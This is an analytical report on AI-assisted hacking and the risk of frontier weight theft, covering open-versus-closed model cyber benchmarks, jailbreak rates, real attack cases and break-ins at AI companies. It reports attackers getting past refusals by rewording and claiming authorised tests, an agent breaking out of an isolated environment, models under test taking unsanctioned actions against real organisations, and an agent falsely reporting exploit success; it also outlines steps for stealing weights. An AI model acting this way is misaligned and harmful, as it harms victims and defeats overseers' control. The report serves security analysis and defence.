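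The gap was larger on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hacking model of its time. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. AISI considers cyber ranges like this one weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few.

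GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, an experienced hacker could plan the attack and give the model single steps, but a novice could not. In that case, open models might help experts more than novices, even though anyone can download them.

Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An amateur with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro, but low prices matter more for tasks that a model can reliably finish. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

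The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate using a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several hacking tests into one score, which puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The best closed models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent of the possible milestones, compared with 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

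On 23 July the two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's overall score is uncertain because it comes only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

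On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Its average was level with that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Measured by first completed attack, it was less than four months behind Mythos Preview, though this comparison rests on that single success.

### GLM-5.3

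Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai's own page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, lists a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score but well below the 76.5 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With six hours per task on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 exploited 130 of 869 flaws, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for Sol.

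Outside testers also found a large improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Irregular tests models on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multistage attacks. GLM-5.2 solved none of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

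The same article gives a reason to discount some of GLM-5.3's other results. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, and in about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. That wouldn't help against software that an AI developer wrote itself and never published.

Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models of that kind "have now arrived". But Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI's index of hacking ability puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so those closed models date from January or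 February, before Mythos Preview.

The disagreement may be partly about which skill matters. The two models look close in exploit writing. Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and CAISI reported 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, although they set up the benchmark differently. An index that covers more skills can still show a wider gap.

Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from a Firefox user's computer if the user merely opened it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to get someone to visit the site. Such an attack on an AI developer might capture an employee's passwords, but not the weights if the developer keeps them off laptops, as RAND expects at SL2 and above.

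### Why safeguards don't bind open models

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can read requests, block suspicious ones, ban users, fix safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has none of these controls over their copies. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged this about GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The model's page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

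Refusal training is one of the few safeguards that remain in an open-weight model, because it changes the weights. But CAISI warns that users can remove a model's refusals by modifying it, so tests of the unmodified model measure only how easily people can misuse it through prompts. Even without modification, open models are easy for attackers to misuse. In the table, a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should refuse.

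| Model | Tester | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 questions with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 exploit-writing tasks | Refused none |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Refused occasionally, but a few repeat attempts were enough |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Exploit writing and attacks on a simulated network | Safeguards did not prevent any of this work |
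| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 13 multistage attacks | Refused none |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Simulated misuse with simple jailbreaks | Safeguards failed 64 to 100 per cent of the time |

In the two results, GLM-5.2 refused when the wording made a bad purpose obvious and cooperated when the request looked like ordinary technical work. A thief needs help with the technical work and has no reason to mention the purpose.

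Later training can also add abilities. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to additional training. Another group with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough computing power and suitable training tasks could have attempted the same. Tests of an open model at release therefore don't show the most that attackers could eventually do with it.

However, running the largest open models without supervision takes expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each. CAISI ran the model's equally large predecessor on data-centre chips. An amateur with $1,000 can't buy such hardware and could rent it only briefly.

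Paying a company to run the model is cheaper than paying for servers. Z.ai's subscriptions start at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. But a company that hosts the model can monitor and ban its customers, much as a closed developer can. The attackers who can avoid monitoring, which is what makes open models attractive to them, are therefore mostly those who can pay for servers or manage with a smaller model.

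### Jailbreaks and other people's accounts

The published gap between open and closed models overstates the difference for an attacker. CAISI tested the best closed models with most of their safeguards off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. An attacker can therefore use nearly all of the ability measured in an open model, but only as much of a closed model's ability as the safeguards allow.

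How much model safeguards let through is disputed. Fasano and colleagues report that the jailbreaks that worked on GLM-5.3 never worked on Claude models with safeguards. But Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies and met hardly any resistance from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, but the hacker still completed the work.

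These findings are compatible because Anthropic tested a particular set of simple jailbreaks, and the hacker used models that were several months old. Uren points out a harder problem, which is that criminal hacking and legitimate security testing look alike unless the developer knows who is asking and why.

Developers can respond by checking users' identities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of writing exploits. This makes registered accounts valuable to attackers. An attacker who hijacks one, or buys access from a dishonest customer, may not need a jailbreak, because the developer has already loosened the safeguards for that account.

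Attackers who use a model through its developer's service can lose access, unlike those who have downloaded one. A developer that notices suspicious use can close the account halfway through an attack, although faster models such as GPT-6.2 Astra leave less time to do this.

### When an ability reaches each class

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability in April. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model reaches the same level between August and November, though some attackers can get that ability sooner.

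| Attacker | Most likely source | When |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Open model run by a hosting company | August to November, if the host doesn't stop them |
| OC2 | Open model, hosted or on rented servers | August to November |
| OC3, crime syndicate | The same, or hijacked access to the closed model | August to November, or as early as April with hijacked access |
| OC3, insider at the developer | The closed model itself | Before April, if employees can use it before release |
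| OC4 and OC5 | Their own models, hijacked access or an open model | Possibly April or earlier, and November at the latest |

The lag in exploit writing roughly fits this pattern. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, a little under five months later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could take over AISI's hardened network, in September 2026. If the same lag holds, an open-weight model with that ability would arrive between January and April 2027.

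That forecast could easily be wrong. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the largest recent jumps, and its results show a longer lag on long attacks than on short tasks. The dates also mark only when attackers can get a model. Stealing weights with it would take longer, because they still need time to learn about the target and to try again after failures.

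### Are restrictions on closed models pointless?

Uren argues that routine hacking no longer requires the best models, and that the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now do the same with a free model on a local machine. Uren also argues that governments can't keep dangerous models from criminals for long, so they should concentrate on improving security instead.

This argument is convincing for poorly defended companies, because keeping this year's model from attackers doesn't protect a company that last year's model can break into. Frontier developers are harder targets, and the quality of the attacker's model still matters against them. Even Sol failed every time on AISI's hardened network, and GLM-5.3 would probably have failed too, since it is well behind Sol at writing exploits. Uren also conceded in June that attackers could not yet rely on open models to run whole campaigns. That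 became less certain a month later, when Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, though on a network with no defenders.

The other reply is that a delay of a few months is useful. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software while access was limited. How useful the delay is depends on whether software makers and their customers can also patch such flaws within 4 to 7 months. AI developers are better placed than most, because they can use their own models to search their own systems for flaws before anyone else gets a comparable tool.

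Lambert questions how dangerous open weights are. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from the start, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaw disclosures that month, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. The lack of visible change is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to put a new model to use and victims may not notice a quiet theft for months. The October disclosures are also weak evidence of harm, since they include flaws that defenders found and reported.

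*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat. Its evidence is that Kimi K3, an earlier model, failed to run its own code on any ExploitBench task. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher on that test, so Kimi K3's result is little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after US models refused to help. Registration reduces this problem for organisations that sign up in advance, but a company that first needs such a model during an attack may not have time to apply.

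## Recorded attacks by criminals and states using AI

Records of real attacks show whether attackers are using the AI abilities measured in tests. Most of the detailed cases involve weaker models than the tests do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and every hacker it describes used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models.

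### Attackers with little skill

The unskilled attacker recorded in the most detail is a man who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He ran his AI agents on a server he had also broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working folder and gave it to security researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes what they found.

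The attacker typed vague instructions such as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. After each successful break-in, it drafted a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. The attacker mainly gave the agents targets, told them the work was an authorised security test, and reworded the few requests they refused.

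In February 2026, someone broke into a software developer's server. Two weeks later, the developer's entire Claude installation was on a server the attacker controlled, so he probably paid nothing for the AI. The logs don't show whether he made any money, but they include his full name, on a CV he had asked Claude to improve.

Neither account describes the victims' defences, but OALABS discusses exploits for flaws that were already public. RAND's 2024 ratings gave even amateurs a score of 3 against companies that fail to patch such flaws, so each break-in is consistent with those ratings. It is more surprising that someone who knew so little broke into 14 companies.

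The attacker known as JadePuffer left even more of the work to AI. In *JADEPUFFER*, written for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, Clark (2026) calls the case the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. An AI agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and searched the server for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with other databases, and left a ransom note. When one login failed, the agent found the cause and issued a working fix within 31 seconds.

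Both servers were easy targets. The Langflow flaw had been public for more than a year, and the database server accepted administrator logins from the internet. Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read, so the Langflow server may have been a decoy set up to record attackers.

The agent displayed the encryption key once but failed to save it, so a victim who paid still couldn't have recovered the data. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation. It also belongs to an active wallet, so Clark can't tell whether the attacker owned it or the model had reproduced it from its training data.

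It is unclear how much a person contributed. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator password, and Sysdig never saw where the password came from, so a person may have supplied it. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks a person still directed the model and seemed unskilled.

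JadePuffer soon fixed the problem with the key. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same attacker returned to the Langflow server in July with purpose-built ransomware, which stores the key in a form the attacker can unlock. It encrypts about 180 file types, including the common formats for model weights. The agent also had to break out of the isolated environment in which Langflow ran, and it developed a working method in under five and a half minutes.

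This was sabotage rather than theft, since the program can't send files anywhere and Sysdig saw no data leave. But an attacker who can encrypt a weights file can usually read it too, and a small specialised model is much quicker to copy than a frontier model. Weak attackers may already be able to steal such models from companies that keep them on neglected servers.

Anthropic's report describes a more capable lone attacker, a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets in a month-long campaign, using stolen access keys for AI services throughout. AI agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from other models. The activist breached at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program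 for running websites. Claude helped to develop and debug the exploit.

Weak attackers can often choose the easiest victims, unlike someone who wants frontier weights. Anthropic reported that the criminal behind the 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations found targets partly by scanning for devices exposed to the internet, and left both tactical and strategic decisions to Claude.

### Crime syndicates

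ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, is closer to RAND's OC3. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates, who began most of their break-ins with stolen passwords or keys. One of them ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys that developers had left in the code. Another used a single stolen key to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In an attack on a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data from about 200 of its customers.

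The affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, so criminals can steal roughly as much data as a frontier model contains from some companies. Anthropic does not say how long the transfer took or whether the provider limited outgoing data. A company that regularly sends customers their records may also find it harder to spot a large theft than an AI developer whose weights should never leave the company.

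### State and suspected state operations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Delimiter's *AI Agent Used in Autonomous Cyber Espionage Campaign*, the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own, including reconnaissance, writing exploits and trying to move through networks. The attackers had to manipulate the model into taking part and to check its results, some of which it had invented.

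That percentage measures how much of the work the agent did, not how much it improved the group's chances of success. A state can hire people for the same tasks, so the agent may mainly have saved labour. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent could also include the hardest decisions.

The group succeeded in only a small number of cases, whereas the French-speaking activist got into a third of 42 targets. But large technology companies and financial institutions are probably much harder to break into than the websites of political organisations, so success rates from different campaigns are weak evidence of the attackers' relative skill.

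Another group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group took over the systems of at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it redirect guests' traffic and try to infect their devices. AI handled much of the operation, from sending fraudulent emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People intervened mainly to refine the automated procedures.

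The Russian-speaking group also had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Sophos, a security company, found a different attacker running similar tests with a dozen agents, which produced nearly 80 modules in days instead of weeks. But Sophos thinks it is difficult for AI to avoid detection inside a network, because there is no public collection of stealth techniques for models to learn from and their training doesn't reward stealth.

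These findings are compatible because an attacker can obtain a security product and test against it repeatedly, but can't practise against a company's security staff. A frontier developer that relies mainly on commercial products to detect malware is therefore more exposed than one whose staff also investigate unusual behaviour.

It is less certain that a state was behind SecFlow, a system for coordinating AI attackers. The security company Hunt.io described it in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (September 2026). The operator gave SecFlow short objectives, and it divided the work among specialised agents. SecFlow could switch between Claude and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, so a ban by one developer would not have stopped it.

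The agents organised the attacks, but the exploitation relied on conventional tools, public exploit code and leaked passwords. Hunt.io lists eight known flaws that SecFlow's operator used or tried to use. The newest had been public for about two years and the oldest for almost twelve.

In the most extensive break-in, the attacker stole passwords, 822 staff account records and some health documents from a government office in Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The office's web application let the attacker upload program files, and its database server ran a version of Windows from the early 2010s. The attacker also got into a university's campus-card system and an education company's AI platform, whose management system didn't require a login.

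SecFlow produced false reports of success. One agent claimed without evidence that an exploit had worked, and other agents kept receiving tasks based on that claim even after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. A skilled person reading the results closely would probably have stopped this.

Hunt.io describes the operator only as Chinese-speaking. Some targets, such as the archives of a Taiwanese political party and Indonesia's foreign ministry, would plausibly interest the Chinese government. But another target, a district office in Beijing, would be a strange choice for Chinese spies, so SecFlow is weak evidence of what OC4 attackers do with AI.

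### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

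The rise began soon after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, but the timing alone doesn't show that this model caused it. Attackers could also download ready-made frameworks that let AI agents run attacks, and Anthropic found several groups using them before September.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. The article links many of the breaches to AI, but the total includes all breaches through unauthorised access, whether or not the attackers used AI. One break-in can also lead to many reports. If a software provider loses the data of 200 customers, as one of ShinyHunters' victims did, each customer may have to file its own report.

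On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Such a warning is evidence of what attackers target, but not of how often they succeed.

Attacks can become more common without well-defended companies becoming easier to breach. If ten times as many attackers try the same old flaws, the number of victims can rise sharply while a company that has fixed those flaws is as safe as before. The NCSC's judgement suggests that most of the rise comes from attacks on such flaws. However, the few attacks that good practice would not have prevented matter most to a frontier developer, and the NCSC's statement gives no details of them.

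### Which attacks become public

Careless attackers are easier to study. OALABS and Hunt.io worked from files that attackers had left accessible to others. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompts and other AI files that hackers had accidentally exposed online. These hackers had all levels of skill, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). One, who seemed to understand little about programming, was building tools to knock websites offline.

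Published cases can overrepresent careless attackers, who are more likely to leave their logs exposed. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use AI, and 20 per cent of the careless ones leave their logs exposed but only 1 per cent of the careful ones do. Researchers would then find 20 careless attackers and one careful one. About 95 per cent of the published cases would involve careless attackers, although they make up only half of the total.

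RAND notes that most advanced intruders of the kind states employ stay hidden for years. A state group that began using AI agents for quiet theft in early 2026 might therefore not appear in public reports until the end of the decade.

AI developers can catch attackers who never leave their own logs exposed, but only if those attackers use the developers' models. If more attackers switch to cheap open models, developers may have fewer cases to report even as attacks increase.

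Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. It has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, and Sysdig sells tools to detect the kind of attack it describes. This selection probably makes AI-assisted attackers look more advanced than they usually are. Relying on exposed logs makes them look clumsier, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

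Anthropic's cases better support its narrower claim, that AI lets one person or a small group run many break-ins at once. Its claim that criminals and state groups now differ mainly in their intentions, and no longer in sophistication, goes further than the cases support. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly started with stolen passwords and keys, while the Russian-speaking group used a more sophisticated method, reaching some of its targets through their hotels' internet service.

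### Has a weak attacker done what RAND thought infeasible?

A RAND score of 1 means that a vector is likely infeasible for the attackers in question. None of these reports shows a weak attacker breaking in with a vector scored 1, but two attackers came close. The table compares the attackers' methods with RAND's scores for known flaws, individual zero-days and zero-days at scale.

| Attacker | Likely class | Method | RAND's score for that class |
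|---|---|---|---|
| The man studied by OALABS | OC1 or OC2 | Known flaws | 3 or 4 |
| JadePuffer | OC1 or OC2 | Known flaws, plus a password of unknown origin | 3 or 4 for the flaws |
| French-speaking activist | OC2 | An undocumented WordPress flaw | 2 |
| Chinese-speaking group that included students | OC2 or OC3, unless a state supported it | A search for many zero-days, with no reported break-in through one | 1 or 2 |

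The activist's attack is the clearest case of a lone attacker using a flaw that was apparently unknown. The activist worked for a month and built custom scanning software, which fits RAND's OC2 category, and RAND already considered such an attack possible at that level. If the activist was really an amateur and AI supplied the missing skill, then the attack succeeded by a method that RAND rated infeasible for amateurs. Anthropic doesn't report how much the activist could have done without AI.

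Even then, the case would be weak evidence about the theft of a developer's weights. Many political websites are probably less protected than the average technology company that RAND had in mind, and breaking into a public website may not help a thief reach the weights. One success also wouldn't prove a score of 1 wrong, since that score allows for occasional successes.

The Chinese-speaking group came closer to having zero-days in large numbers. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates. The group had Claude search around the clock for flaws in the software of network and security products, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed, in its own laboratory, several previously unknown flaws in a major security product of a type that companies use to detect intruders. Flaws in such products could help a thief inside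 a frontier developer's network more than a flaw in WordPress would.

However, Anthropic does not report that the group entered a victim's network through any of these new flaws. The group tried to exploit the network and security products at several government organisations, but at least some of its break-ins relied on weak or stolen passwords. The group's class is also uncertain. Anthropic regards the campaign as espionage, and if a state supported it, the group could belong to OC4, which already scores 4 for this vector.

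Both cases also predate GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show what similar attackers would do with a model of that strength.

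## Break-ins at AI companies

In 2026, security researchers broke into Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI models under test broke into Hugging Face. These cases give some idea of how far AI agents can get inside a real AI company and how far they still are from the weights.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed in the year since. RAND gives two examples of leaked weights, but neither leak began with a break-in. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer that already had a copy. Because the people responsible needed no hacking skill, these leaks show the danger of handing out copies but don't show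 how much AI helps an attacker.

The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. A theft leaves the original file in place, so the victim may never notice, and a thief who wants to use the model privately has no reason to reveal it. The public knows about the Meta and Mistral leaks because someone posted the files.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, and that the FBI is looking into a possible link to the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. This is the best-known espionage accusation of 2026, but it doesn't involve weights, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed them.

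### Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a US security start-up only months old, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was testing the systems under an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Most of the public details come from a draft report that Cathedral showed to the *Washington Post*.

The start-up first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s article. The start-up then turned to commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales, and its agents found a way in within 12 hours.

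Cathedral says the agents reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed the company's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which included business contacts and basic user account records. It said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

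Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how long the attack took. *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's cybersecurity work, said it took "several days". Both figures could be right if Cathedral counted only the successful route and Graham also counted the failed attempts. Graham's longer figure is a fairer measure of what such an attack requires, because a real attacker would also spend time on failed attempts.

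In its draft, Cathedral describes the break-in as a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic replied that the start-up had exaggerated what the break-in meant for national security, had broken the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that neither account is settled and that nobody has named the software or the flaws. Outsiders therefore can't judge how hard the flaws were to find.

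Both sides also have something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Yildirim notes that its chief executive was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought that every company struggles with outside software that connects to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. OpenAI seems to have taken the result seriously too, since a week later it announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences.

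*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. That could be early enough to stop someone who needs days to move a frontier model's weights, though it would be too late to protect a salary list, which takes seconds to copy. But Anthropic said only that it flagged "some" of the activity, and a thief would probably have been more careful than a tester who planned to report the flaws.

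### OpenAI's internal code

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, three researchers at Hacktron, had already got closer to a developer's core systems in July. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how the three combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a mistake in OpenAI's own login system to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees.

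Employees can connect these accounts to other services, such as email, chat and the site where OpenAI stores its code. The researchers used one employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal code repository. This proved they had access without requiring them to read anything sensitive, and they then stopped.

They gained access to the code less than 72 hours after starting work on the forum software. Kanchwala, in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reports that they spent under $3,000 on AI. Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, concluded that anyone could use such tools to break into a company like OpenAI for $200 a month, according to Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*.

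Fredrikson is right about the price of the tools, but "anyone" is an overstatement, because experienced people told the AI where to look. The Hacktron team had spent months looking for weaknesses at frontier AI companies and had examined the forum software before. They suspected that the forum could lead to more important systems, and they chose which component to attack. Claude Opus 4.8 then found, much faster than people would have, that the installed version of this component lacked some security fixes. Nobody has tested whether a beginner with the same model would have thought of the forum.

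OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after the first report. This is evidence of how quickly OpenAI can respond to a warning, but not of how quickly it would notice a theft, because a thief would not have sent a report.

Both break-ins also went outside the rules for testers. Anthropic called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on flaws in other companies' products, and OpenAI had explicitly excluded the forum from its reward programme. Such limits are reasonable, since a company can't give strangers permission to attack its suppliers. But thieves ignore the limits, and researchers who respect them will look least at the software through which both companies' defences failed.

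### Break-ins by models under test

In July 2026, models that AI companies and AISI were testing went beyond their tests and acted against real organisations. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during its tests. The models used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet*.

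AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, some other actions had a limited effect, and AISI has found no real-world harm. However, AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations are evidence that agents can get into real systems as well as simulated ones, without a person directing each step. They are weaker evidence that agents could steal frontier weights. Hugging Face exists mainly to share models that anyone can download, so a thief would not look there for a closed model. Even basic security is also supposed to prevent weak passwords. And AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse, so an ordinary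 customer would not get the same behaviour from these models.

The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. If the alert for a real theft took three days, even a response that fast could come too late to stop it. However, terabytes of outgoing weights should attract attention sooner than the much smaller transfers an agent makes during a hacking exercise.

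### Business systems, code and weights

An AI company's computers fall roughly into three zones: business systems, which hold contracts, salaries and messages; code hosting, which holds the programs that train and run the models; and weight storage, which holds the weights and includes the servers that process customers' requests. An intruder in one zone may have no way into the next, but news reports that a company "was hacked" often don't make clear which zone the intruder reached.

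A thief who starts in the business systems still has to complete roughly five steps:

1. Find out where the weights are and which people or programs may read them.
2. Get from the business systems into the engineering systems.
3. Gain permission to read the weights, or control of a machine that has them loaded.
4. Defeat any controls that prevent copying.
5. Move terabytes of data out before anyone stops the transfer.

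| Break-in | What the intruder reached | Steps left at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Business systems | All five, though internal messages might help with the first |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Employees' accounts and code hosting | The last three, and perhaps part of the first |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Servers of a company that hosts open models | All five |
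| AISI's test runs | Outside organisations and people, mostly without success | All five, after first getting in |

The difference between the first two rows could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief who reaches any step has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. A thief starting in the business systems would then get the weights about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), compared with 12.5 per cent (0.5³) for one who had already completed the first two steps. The real chances are surely not equal, and the last step may be the hardest at a company that limits outgoing data.

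Access to a developer's code can help a thief steal weights in two ways. The code can reveal how the developer stores and loads its models, which an outsider can't easily find out. A malicious change to the code might also run on machines that hold weights, but it would first have to pass review. Hacktron only proposed a change, which OpenAI was free to reject. The proposal's number was above 1.18 million, which gives some idea of how much activity reviewers at a large AI company have to keep up with.

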